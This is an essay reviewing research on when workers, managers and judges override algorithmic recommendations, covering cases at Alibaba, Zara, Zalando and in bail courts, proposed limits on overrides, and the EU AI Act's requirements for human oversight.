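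Inspectors can respond to a new trick when they notice it, without waiting for somebody to revise a formula. But inspectors can be predictable too. In Senegal, they almost never chose firms that reported sales below about 16 million CFA francs (roughly €25,000) a year. The score selected some of these firms, partly because it treated very low reported sales as suspicious. A firm that knew the inspectors' habits could have avoided an audit by reporting very little. None of these studies measured whether firms changed their behaviour to avoid either the score or the inspectors.

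### Would a score stop corruption?

An inspector who chooses targets can spare a friend's business or threaten a firm with an audit to get a bribe. This is a reason to let a formula choose, but in Senegal the score did not reduce corruption.

One possible reason is that the score changed which firms inspectors audited but not how they conducted the audits. Inspectors first send the firm a notice of what they think it owes, and the firm can respond. The amount usually falls before the inspectors confirm it. In the office that handles lawyers, notaries and doctors, the confirmed amount after a full audit averaged 57 percent of the amount in the first notice. Many of those reductions were probably legitimate, but a corrupt inspector could offer one in return for a bribe however the firm had been selected.

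In Dakar, the evidence suggested that collusion was not why officials undervalued expensive property. Officials had nothing to gain from a low estimate in the picture test, but their answers still implied a tax rate for high-end properties similar to the one found in the property census. An agency that saw only the low tax bills might have investigated its staff for bribery instead of giving them the better information about rents that they needed.

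Even when a score chooses the targets, an inspector can still protect a particular firm by leaving its file unopened. In the 2022 records, more than half of the full audits chosen by the score never began. There is no evidence that bribes were the reason, but an authority that wanted to rule them out would have to check the audits that never happened as well as those that did.

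## Why do people override, and do they pick the right cases?

Senegal's tax inspectors may have left cases selected by the risk score unopened because they knew the firms were poor targets, or because a firm without a paper trail is harder to audit. The tax authority should listen to its inspectors if the first reason is right, and make these audits easier if the second is. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drew a similar distinction in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba.

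### Boxes that are hard to pack

Alibaba's software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun and colleagues call an override an information deviation when the worker has a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't. For example, a packer may notice that a down jacket will squash flat and fit in a smaller box. They call it a complexity deviation when the worker can't follow the instruction exactly, or would rather not. For example, the software may have found a way to fit eight items into a small box with a centimetre to spare, but a packer who can't work out how will take a bigger box.

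Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which slowed packing. The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, then had a new algorithm adjust the instructions for those packages in advance.

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. For every 100 targeted packages, workers made about six fewer switches and saved the time it takes to pack four or five packages. If the whole saving came from the avoided switches, each switch had added about four-fifths of a normal packing time. That is possible if a packer has to empty the box and start again, but bigger boxes may also be quicker to pack,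 even for workers who would not have switched.

Under the old algorithm, packers had not switched to a larger box for about 70 percent of the packages the redesign targets, so many of these would now get a bigger box than they need. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), the company may spend more on boxes but saves more through fewer delays.

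The experiment assigned the new instructions to orders at random, so it shows that changing an instruction can prevent overrides. At least some of the packers' switches were therefore a response to the instruction's difficulty. Those switches could still be reasonable, because the old software was designed to fill boxes tightly and did not account for how people would pack them. Similarly, the supermarket ordering system in van Donselaar and colleagues' study left out the work of unpacking.

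### Extra work and a say in the forecast

In Kawaguchi's experiment with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area, the workers who chose the drinks were reluctant to follow the algorithm's advice, even though they had incentives to increase sales. Their main reason was the extra work, according to HKUST (2022), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Changing the drinks takes effort immediately, while any extra sales come later and may be small.

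The algorithm's purpose may have added to the reluctance. According to HKUST (2023), Kawaguchi designed it to automate experiments with the choice of drinks. An algorithm that experiments will sometimes propose a drink mainly to find out how well it sells. A worker whose pay depends on sales may consider such a recommendation too risky to follow.

Workers followed the algorithm more often once it included their own forecasts, perhaps because they trusted advice they had contributed to. But including a worker's forecast also moves the advice closer to what she would have chosen anyway, so she would override it less often even if her opinion of the algorithm had not changed.

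A laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, suggests that people override algorithms at least partly because they don't trust them. Participants who estimated Airbnb prices with an algorithm's help relied on it more when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise, especially if they were on fixed pay. Paying participants for performance also increased their reliance. The vending-machine workers' incentives were not enough to make them follow the algorithm's advice, perhaps because following it took physical work.

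### Old habits at Zara

People may also override because they are still pursuing the goal they had before they had the software. Boston's restaurant inspectors seem to have kept using their own rules of thumb. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports a similar pattern in clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara.

At Zara, a manager in each country decides how far to cut prices during clearance sales. Before 2008, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also liked to merge price groups, which left them fewer decisions to make. Zara then built a system that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. In a pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent.

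The old rule and the new system can produce different prices even when both are applied to the same facts. Suppose a store has 100 coats that sell for €100 in season. At €50 it would sell 70 and take €3,500. At €30 it would sell all 100 and take €3,000. The system recommends €50, but a manager who wants to clear the stock will choose €30.

In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61 percent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 percent in franchise countries. They overrode mostly to charge less. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone that week, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20 percent. Each extra week the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point, which would fit with managers still trying to clear the stock.

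The managers' pay rose with revenue, so it was not an obvious reason for their overrides. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the managers' screens drew attention to the wrong figures. The screens displayed stock and speed of sales prominently, as the old reports had. Screens may have similarly misled supermarket staff who cut orders after a stockout.

A heavier workload had no consistent effect on overrides. With each extra price group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The researchers suggest that franchise managers left the harder problems to the software. Managers of Zara's own stores all worked at its headquarters in Spain and may have wanted to prove themselves to their colleagues.

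In 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the screen, calculated as clearance revenue divided by the value of the starting stock at full price. In the example, the score would be 35 at the higher price and 30 at the lower one. Adherence hardly changed. In 2012 Zara also showed each manager's score from the same week of the previous year, and adherence in franchise countries rose by more than 9 percentage points relative to the other countries. The earlier score gave managers a point of comparison, so one who had scored 32 the year before could see that 35 was an improvement.

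This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Alibaba because every country got the new screens at the same time. The researchers had to use Zara's own stores as the comparison group, but the managers of those stores had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too. Adherence rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell by 5 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this change could be regression to the mean, where unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average.

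Revenue scores also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study doesn't estimate how much of that came from adherence or compare individual overrides with the prices they replaced. The pilot is good evidence that the recommendations were better on average, but some of the managers' price cuts may still have been right.

### Distrust and overconfidence

The best-known explanation for overrides is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated in laboratory experiments published in 2015. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes relied on it less, even when it still did better than the human alternative, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

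In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform whose algorithm suggested where to wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a suggestion if it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else.

This differs from the laboratory finding. A driver who has waited at a station every Tuesday afternoon without getting a fare has learnt something about the station, and may be right to stay away. Other drivers' movements can be informative too. The platform's goal may also differ from the driver's. *Algorithm Aversion* notes that algorithms designed for the whole system can create misaligned incentives. If the platform sends ten drivers to an area to shorten passengers' waits, some of those drivers may earn less than they would have elsewhere. Drivers'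 past experience and colleagues weren't randomly assigned, so the associations don't prove that either caused the refusals.

In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of recent economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds that people sometimes underuse good systems because the systems are opaque or seem to threaten users' autonomy, but also rely too much on poor ones. Irlenbusch concludes that aversion alone doesn't explain the evidence.

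Some people reject an algorithm because they overrate their own judgment. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which 754 managers could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. Without feedback, 34 percent did so, compared with 50 percent of those who learnt how well their own hiring decisions had turned out. The difference is causal evidence that overconfidence plays a part, although the managers were not hiring for their own firms.

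Field experiments support difficult instructions and the exclusion of people's own forecasts as explanations for overrides at work. The causal evidence for distrust after errors and for overconfidence comes mainly from experiments outside the workplace. The evidence on habit and salient figures at Zara, and on drivers' past experience, is correlational.

### Confident in the wrong places

An override is most likely to help where the software is weak and the person knows more. But *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the field experiment on store ordering, found that managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise and most when it was least precise. The researchers called this the compliance trap and suggested that managers trust themselves when demand is steady and the task seems easy, and turn to the algorithm when demand is changing and the task seems hard.

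Overriding the software wherever one feels most confident is a poor rule. Suppose the software's forecast for milk is typically wrong by 5 cartons and the manager's by 8. For ice cream in a heatwave, the software is wrong by 30 tubs and the manager by 20. She feels surer about milk, and her milk forecasts are more accurate than her ice cream forecasts. But she should override only the ice cream forecast, because that is where she is more accurate than the software.

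Other field evidence is mixed. The workers in Kawaguchi's study also followed advice more readily where sales were volatile, but the car-parts managers in Choi and colleagues' study overrode slightly more often when demand was volatile.

The compliance trap itself is uncertain. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) appears to report the same experiment, but its abstract no longer mentions the trap and treats the overrides more favourably. Managers ordered popular items early, or in larger amounts, when they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected. They postponed orders for slow sellers because they worried about excess stock. The earlier abstract had linked much the same behaviour to bias.

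The newer interpretation is plausible because the system used only a moving average of past sales. Chong reports in *Digitally-assisted empowerment* that managers ordered more drinks for heatwaves, which such an average can't anticipate. But the interpretation depends partly on what managers said in interviews about their own decisions. The stores that got the system improved their service levels by 2.9 percent without holding more stock, and their managers spent 36.5 percent less time on ordering. Those figures don't show whether the managers' overrides added to the gain or reduced it.

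The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which participants predicting demand tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful private information. This is another reason people can override the wrong recommendations.

Suppose a manager always orders the midpoint between the software's sales forecast and her own. One week the software forecasts 100, and she expects 140 because she has heard about a street festival. She orders 120, and customers want 140. The next week the forecasts are the same, but hers is based on a hunch. She orders 120 again, and customers want 100. She ordered 20 too few when she knew about the festival and 20 too many when she had only a hunch. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem, because they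 could better tell when they had information it lacked.

Some people override the right cases. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child-welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline workers had the score and also learned about the family from the call.

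### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues tested in an experiment whether a score that could easily have been different would sway experts. They built two models to help admissions officers at a selective American university, training them on slightly different sets of past years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. Those scores differed by an average of about two points on a scale from 1 to 10.

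The researchers randomly chose which model's score officers saw for each applicant. Officers saw only that score, with no indication of its uncertainty. The experiment therefore tests whether a score's uncertainty affects decisions, not how experts react when they are shown that uncertainty.

Where the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when the higher score was shown, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so showing the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter.

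If officers did largely ignore the differences between scores, they protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model, but they also ignored any useful information in those differences. Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but that may be mainly because officers and models were judging many of the same grades and essays. Officers also had recommendation letters, which the models lacked. The people in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, who mostly sided with the AI, had much less information.

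Admissions has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers were right to rely on their own judgment.

### Good and bad price cuts at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando measured the effect of overrides on profit by blocking some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there. Three of the four researchers work for the company.

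An algorithm sets Zalando's prices each week, separately for each country. Managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to cut the price. They may do so because they have noticed a trend that the sales data don't yet show. However, each manager proposes the same discount for all countries, so a cut that suits one market also applies in markets it doesn't suit.

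Before the first experiment, the researchers used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's. They ranked the overrides by the difference and included only the half with the worse predicted effect on margin, because blocking those seemed less risky. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their proposals in response. The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every override in the treatment group.

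| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit | 95% confidence interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| – predicted worse half | −21% | +10% | −9% to +30% |
| – predicted better half | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

(The figures for the second experiment cover only products with an approved override.)

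The 237 percent change makes the effect look larger than it was because it is measured against a small total. With overrides in place, one half of the products in the first experiment made a profit and the other half made a loss, and these partly cancelled out.

In the second experiment, the better half of the overrides clearly raised profit, because profit fell by about a third when they were blocked. But managers also made many price cuts that had no measurable benefit, and the first experiment suggests that such cuts can do serious harm. The effect of all overrides together on profit is uncertain. In a simpler comparison that ignores the two groups' profits before the experiment, blocking all overrides lowered profit by 30 percent, but that estimate is only borderline statistically significant.

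Software could predict which overrides would help, even though overrides are meant to add knowledge that the software lacks. As an explanation, Huelden and colleagues point to the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which a manager's override can exceed. If the forecast also supports the manager's lower price, the override allows a cut that the limits had prevented. Some of the best overrides may therefore have worked because the limits were too tight, and Zalando could get part of the same benefit by loosening them.

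The experiments lasted only 15 and 13 days, which is short for fashion, so the measured profits leave out the later effects of a price cut. A cut that clears slow-selling coats in October may save the company from a deeper one in January, while a cut that sells out a popular coat may lose it full-price sales in December.

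## Who should be allowed to override, and on what terms?

At Zalando, the average effect of overrides combined price cuts that raised profit with others that had no measurable benefit. An average can also combine people who override well with people who override badly. An organisation that could tell them apart might let the good ones keep overriding and restrict everyone else.

The best evidence on this comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Courts suit the question better than shops or employers do because each judge makes hundreds of similar decisions, the rota largely determines which judge gets which defendant, and the records show both the software's recommendation and the judge's decision.

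### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, working paper 2023, journal article 2025) studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm scored defendants on facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16 percent. The 62 judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

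The judges' one legal aim was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

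The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers faced the selective labels problem. They dealt with it by comparing judges:

1. They took all the defendants below a given risk score and worked out what share of them each judge had released.
2. They plotted that share against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released.
3. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The height of the line there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant below that score had gone free.

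The method works because judges on the same shifts received similar defendants. For cases where the algorithm recommended release, the line reached 13.8 percent. The researchers did not have to extend the line far, because many judges had released nearly all the low-scoring defendants.

At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although the second figure is imprecise. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the city had released everybody. This would mean that the judges detained people who were less risky on average than those they released, but the 14.7 percent has a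 margin of error of about two points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

The other 10 percent of judges, about six people, beat the algorithm. Given the margin of error, the share could be anywhere from zero to about a fifth. But the differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half.

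### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to study these differences. The better group contained every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so it probably included some judges who did not beat the algorithm.

The better judges did not override less often than the others. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and work as a prosecutor also made no clear difference. Only former police officers differed clearly, and they were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

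The better judges and the other judges treated the facts in the algorithm's formula in nearly the same way. The researchers used those facts to model each group's habits, and the two models would have produced almost identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The other judges did worse than the model of their habits, which is the pattern Kuncel and colleagues reported for experts. The better judges did better than their model, so they seem to have had good reasons for departing from their habits.

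Those reasons had to come from information outside the formula. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that also included details such as the defendant's address and signs of mental illness. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict risk. They also gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

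The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was about 6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

### Is it worth finding the good ones?

As a rough estimate from the study's figures, a court would reduce misconduct by about 2.7 points if it let only the better judges override, and by 2.4 points if it ended all overrides. Compared with the algorithm, the better judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points and the others raised it by 3.5. Since the overall average was an increase of 2.4 points, the better group must have handled about a fifth of the cases.

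Most of the gain comes from restricting the weaker judges. Exempting the better ones adds only 0.3 points, and even that is probably too high, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results that they then averaged. The court would also have to identify the better judges, and even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers considered the estimates too noisy to grade individuals reliably.

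Other organisations have even less data on each decision-maker. Exception rates varied widely among the hiring managers Hoffman and colleagues studied, but a typical manager made only about 205 hires. Boston's inspectors averaged fewer than 20 visits each during the pilot.

This study covers one city and one simple algorithm, and its judges rarely questioned the defendant. A hiring manager who interviews an applicant for an hour may learn more. A better algorithm would leave less room for good overrides. When the researchers tried a more sophisticated one, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 percent. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help, and that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions so far.

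If an organisation can't pick out its best people, it can set terms that apply to everyone and make poor overrides less likely.

### A minimum average score

Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, a draft of an article published in 2021, looked for the best way to restrict a manager's hiring choices. Under the resulting rule, the manager may hire anyone she likes as long as the average test score of her hires does not fall below a set minimum. An employer could instead cap the number of exceptions each manager makes.

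In Frankel's model, the firm sees only test scores. The manager also has her own impression of each applicant's quality, but she cares about other things too, such as whether the applicant is friendly. The firm can't tell how much each of these influences her choice. If two applicants have the same score and she wants them equally, no rule can make her choose the more talented one over the friendlier one.

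The firm can still learn something from how much she wants an applicant, because part of her enthusiasm reflects quality. When scores, impressions and biases all follow bell curves, the firm's best estimate of an applicant's quality has a simple form:

Estimated quality = *a* × test score + *b* × manager's enthusiasm

Here *b* is between 0 and 1, because some of the enthusiasm is bias. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5. If one applicant scores 10 points lower than another, his estimated quality is 1 point lower, so the firm would want to hire him instead only if the manager rates him at least 2 points higher. The firm would like the manager to apply this exchange rate to every applicant.

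A minimum average makes her do so. If the minimum is 70 and she hires someone who scored 50, she has to make up 20 points elsewhere, perhaps by hiring two people who scored 80 instead of two she liked better who scored 70. She will do that only for an applicant she wants very much. Raising the minimum makes each point harder to recover, so she needs more enthusiasm to justify a low scorer. The firm sets the minimum at the level where she trades points against enthusiasm at the same rate the firm would. She then hires exactly the people the firm would choose if it could see how much she wanted each applicant.

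Whether an override is allowed under a minimum average score also depends on its size, while a simple cap limits only the number of overrides. Under a cap, hiring someone who scored 69 ahead of someone who scored 70 counts as one override, and so does hiring someone who scored 40. Under a minimum average, the first choice lowers the total score of those hired by 1 point and the second lowers it by 30.

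The minimum should be lower for a manager who is good at judging people and higher for one who is biased. But both kinds of manager want to hire more low scorers, so the firm can't tell them apart by their choices. Frankel shows that, under certain conditions, a single minimum for all managers is still the best rule. Managers with little private information and little bias will stay above it anyway.

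The proofs assume very many applicants. In simulations with 12 to 96 applicants, where the firm hired a third of them, the rule still achieved a large share of the possible gain and did better than a separate quota for each range of scores. The evidence is all theory and simulation, and a real firm would face problems the model leaves out. The applicants with the best scores may decline their offers, leaving the manager below the minimum through no fault of her own. If one group scores lower on the test, as minority applicants did at the retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied, each hire from that group will use up more of her points. The rule could then create a group disparity, even if the manager would have treated the groups equally.

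### A budget of overrides

Another option is to give each person a fixed number of overrides per month or year. Pokharel and colleagues worked out that a person should use one only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it for later.

A caseworker might have one override left. In any week, there is a half chance that using it would achieve nothing, a quarter chance that it would gain 12 points of benefit and a quarter chance that it would gain 28. In the last week, she should use it for any gain, because it is about to expire. Saving it for that week is worth 10 points on average (¼ × 12 + ¼ × 28), so with two weeks left she should accept a gain of 12. With three weeks left, saving it is worth 15 points on average, so she should turn down a gain of 12 and hope for 28.

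Pokharel and colleagues prove that doubling every gain from overriding would not change how often a decision-maker overrides, because the value of waiting would double too. Her timing depends on how the gains are spread, so she should wait if a few cases matter far more than the rest and use her overrides early if most gains are similar.

In the St. Louis homelessness data, caseworkers overrode more often on Mondays, early in the financial year, and when scarce housing places opened up. This fits with people rationing their overrides, but staffing and the timing of new cases could produce the same pattern. The caseworkers had no formal override budget, so the data do not show how one would affect their decisions.

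The model also assumes that the caseworker always knows how much an override would gain. She therefore never makes a harmful one, and a tighter budget can only make the model's results worse. The case for a budget depends on staff who make mistakes but can tell their strong reasons from their weak ones, because they would drop their weakest overrides first. Judges who do worse than chance would just make fewer bad overrides, and might drop some good ones too. A budget that expires also encourages people to use up what is left on cases that hardly need an override.

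### Written reasons

Kuncel and colleagues suggested that assessors who change a formula's score should write down why. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, makes a similar proposal for health inspectors in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*. He wants cities to allow "documented exceptions", a term he takes from the law professor William Simon. An inspector could depart from a rule that does not fit the situation, then record what she did instead. Goldsmith sees the record as a way to give inspectors more freedom without letting them abuse it, but he offers no data on whether it works.

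Requiring written reasons could improve overrides in two ways. The effort of writing may discourage people from overriding on only a hunch. The organisation can also compare the reasons with the results. If "street festival" is usually a good reason for a larger order and "feels too high" a bad one for a smaller order, the organisation can tell managers and add a calendar of festivals to the software.

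Some evidence suggests that how easily people can defend a decision affects whether they make it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for the judge, for example because she can share the blame if something goes wrong. Requiring written reasons would add to the effort of departing from the recommendation. That should reduce overrides, but it may prevent good ones as well as bad ones, especially when the person is busy or finds her reason hard to put into words.

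Requiring a supervisor's approval makes overriding even harder, and may favour caution. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court staff could recommend an override to the judge in specific situations if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judges, who needed nobody's approval, overrode the algorithm both to release defendants and to detain them. The staff may have had other reasons for being stricter, but a supervisor is more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a detained one who would not have.

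### Advice for people who follow only some of it

An organisation can change what the software recommends instead of restricting people. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, point out that most software is designed to find the best decision, assuming people will carry it out. They developed a method for finding the best advice when people will follow only part of it.

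The difference matters most when one step depends on another. Suppose a supplier cuts its price every Tuesday. The software could recommend skipping Monday's order and placing a double order on Tuesday. The store gains €100 if the manager follows both steps. If she skips Monday's order but places only her usual order on Tuesday, the shelf runs empty and the store loses €100. If she ignores Monday's advice, she orders as usual on both days and nothing changes. A simpler plan is to order as usual on Monday and a little extra on Tuesday, which gains €30 if she follows Tuesday's advice and nothing if she does not.

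| Chance that she follows each piece of advice | Average gain from the two-step plan | Average gain from the simpler plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €100 | €30 |
| 90% | €72 | €27 |
| 60% | €12 | €18 |
| 40% | −€8 | €12 |

The two-step plan is the best decision, but recommending it is best only if she follows each recommendation more than 65 percent of the time. If she follows each one less than 50 percent of the time, recommending the plan does more harm than giving no advice.

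Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's framework is theoretical, but Alibaba tested a related idea when it adjusted its packing instructions in advance.

Adjusting recommendations to allow for expected overrides gives a worse plan to people who would have followed the better one. It can also make the advice misleading. If the software calculates that 100 cartons is right and predicts that a manager will settle on the midpoint between its number and her own 140, it could recommend 60 so that she ends up at 100. Once she notices, she will have good reason to stop trusting it.

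### Which limits have been tried?

Evidence from real workplaces supports only some of these ideas. The table also includes limits found in the retail and hiring studies.

| Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Minimum average test score | Theory and simulation |
| Budget of overrides | Theory, with data from caseworkers who had no formal budget |
| Written reasons | Argument only |
| Advice that allows for partial adherence | Theory, plus a field experiment on a related idea at Alibaba |
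| Blocking the overrides that software predicts will do worst | Two field experiments at Zalando, with a clear gain in profit in one |
| Blocking order cuts soon after a stockout | Simulation using supermarket records |
| Allowing vetoes only on new products | Calculation from a field experiment with car parts |
| Strongly discouraging the hiring of low scorers | In use at a retail chain, but not compared with a looser policy |

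The limits with the best evidence restrict particular kinds of override rather than the total number. To set them, an organisation must first find out where its people go wrong. An override budget or a minimum average score needs less of this research, so it is easier to introduce but also easier to set at the wrong level.

### What tight limits would lose

The most obvious loss from banning overrides is private information. At the car-parts chain, a general ban would have stopped merchants' profitable vetoes on new parts as well as their bad ones on older parts.

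Limits on overrides may also discourage people from gathering information. Frankel's model assumes that the manager forms her impressions of applicants without effort, but a real manager who knows that an interview can hardly change the outcome may stop preparing for it and so have nothing to add. There is less evidence about morale, although some managers told Glaeser and colleagues that flexibility helped to prevent burnout.

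A third danger is that nobody will be able to catch the software's mistakes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that even where judges should mostly follow a rule, we may want to let them override it when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. The missing trousers in Baek and colleagues' ordering game were an error of this kind.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores. If the county had required staff to follow every score, it would have chosen some families to investigate, or not to investigate, because of the fault.

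The study is evidence for keeping some way to override, but not for leaving overrides unlimited, because it does not show that staff caught every wrong score or that their overrides were right on ordinary days. It also exposes a weakness in fixed override budgets. If each worker may override five scores a week and a software fault makes fifty wrong, the worker runs out of overrides when they are most needed. An organisation with such a budget would need to let staff report suspected software faults without using up their overrides.

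### What the law requires

European Union law will limit employers' freedom to decide who may override hiring software and on what terms. The AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

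As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply to high-risk systems used in employment from December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force.

The EU AI Act may make some limits on overrides difficult to use in hiring. Article 14 refers to a person's ability to reject the system's output "in any particular situation", and a manager who has used up a fixed allowance of overrides can't do that. Requiring a minimum average score across the people she hires seems easier to reconcile with the Act, since she could still hire any one applicant, though not any combination of applicants. How regulators and courts will treat such rules is still unknown. Stock-ordering software is not on the Act's list of high-risk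 uses, so retailers can experiment more freely with limits on overrides.

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that human oversight duties rely on a skill people often lack, citing research showing that people usually misjudge when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice. Police officers have followed incorrect advice even when they were free to reject it. Judges in several parts of the United States have often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail. Green concludes that human discretion can add inconsistency and bias instead of correcting the algorithm's.

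The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports the main part of this argument, since 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. But almost as many defendants went free before trial (83 percent) as the algorithm recommended releasing (84 percent). The harm came from judges detaining the wrong people, and a regulator who looked only at the overall release rate would have missed it. The child-welfare study is a better example of what lawmakers hope for, because staff did tend to resist the faulty scores.

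Article 14 warns about relying too much on software but not about rejecting good advice, which was the more serious mistake for most of the bail judges. Training might reduce both mistakes. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but did not test this. An employer could apparently satisfy the Act by appointing a trained person with the authority to override, without checking whether that person's overrides led to better hires.
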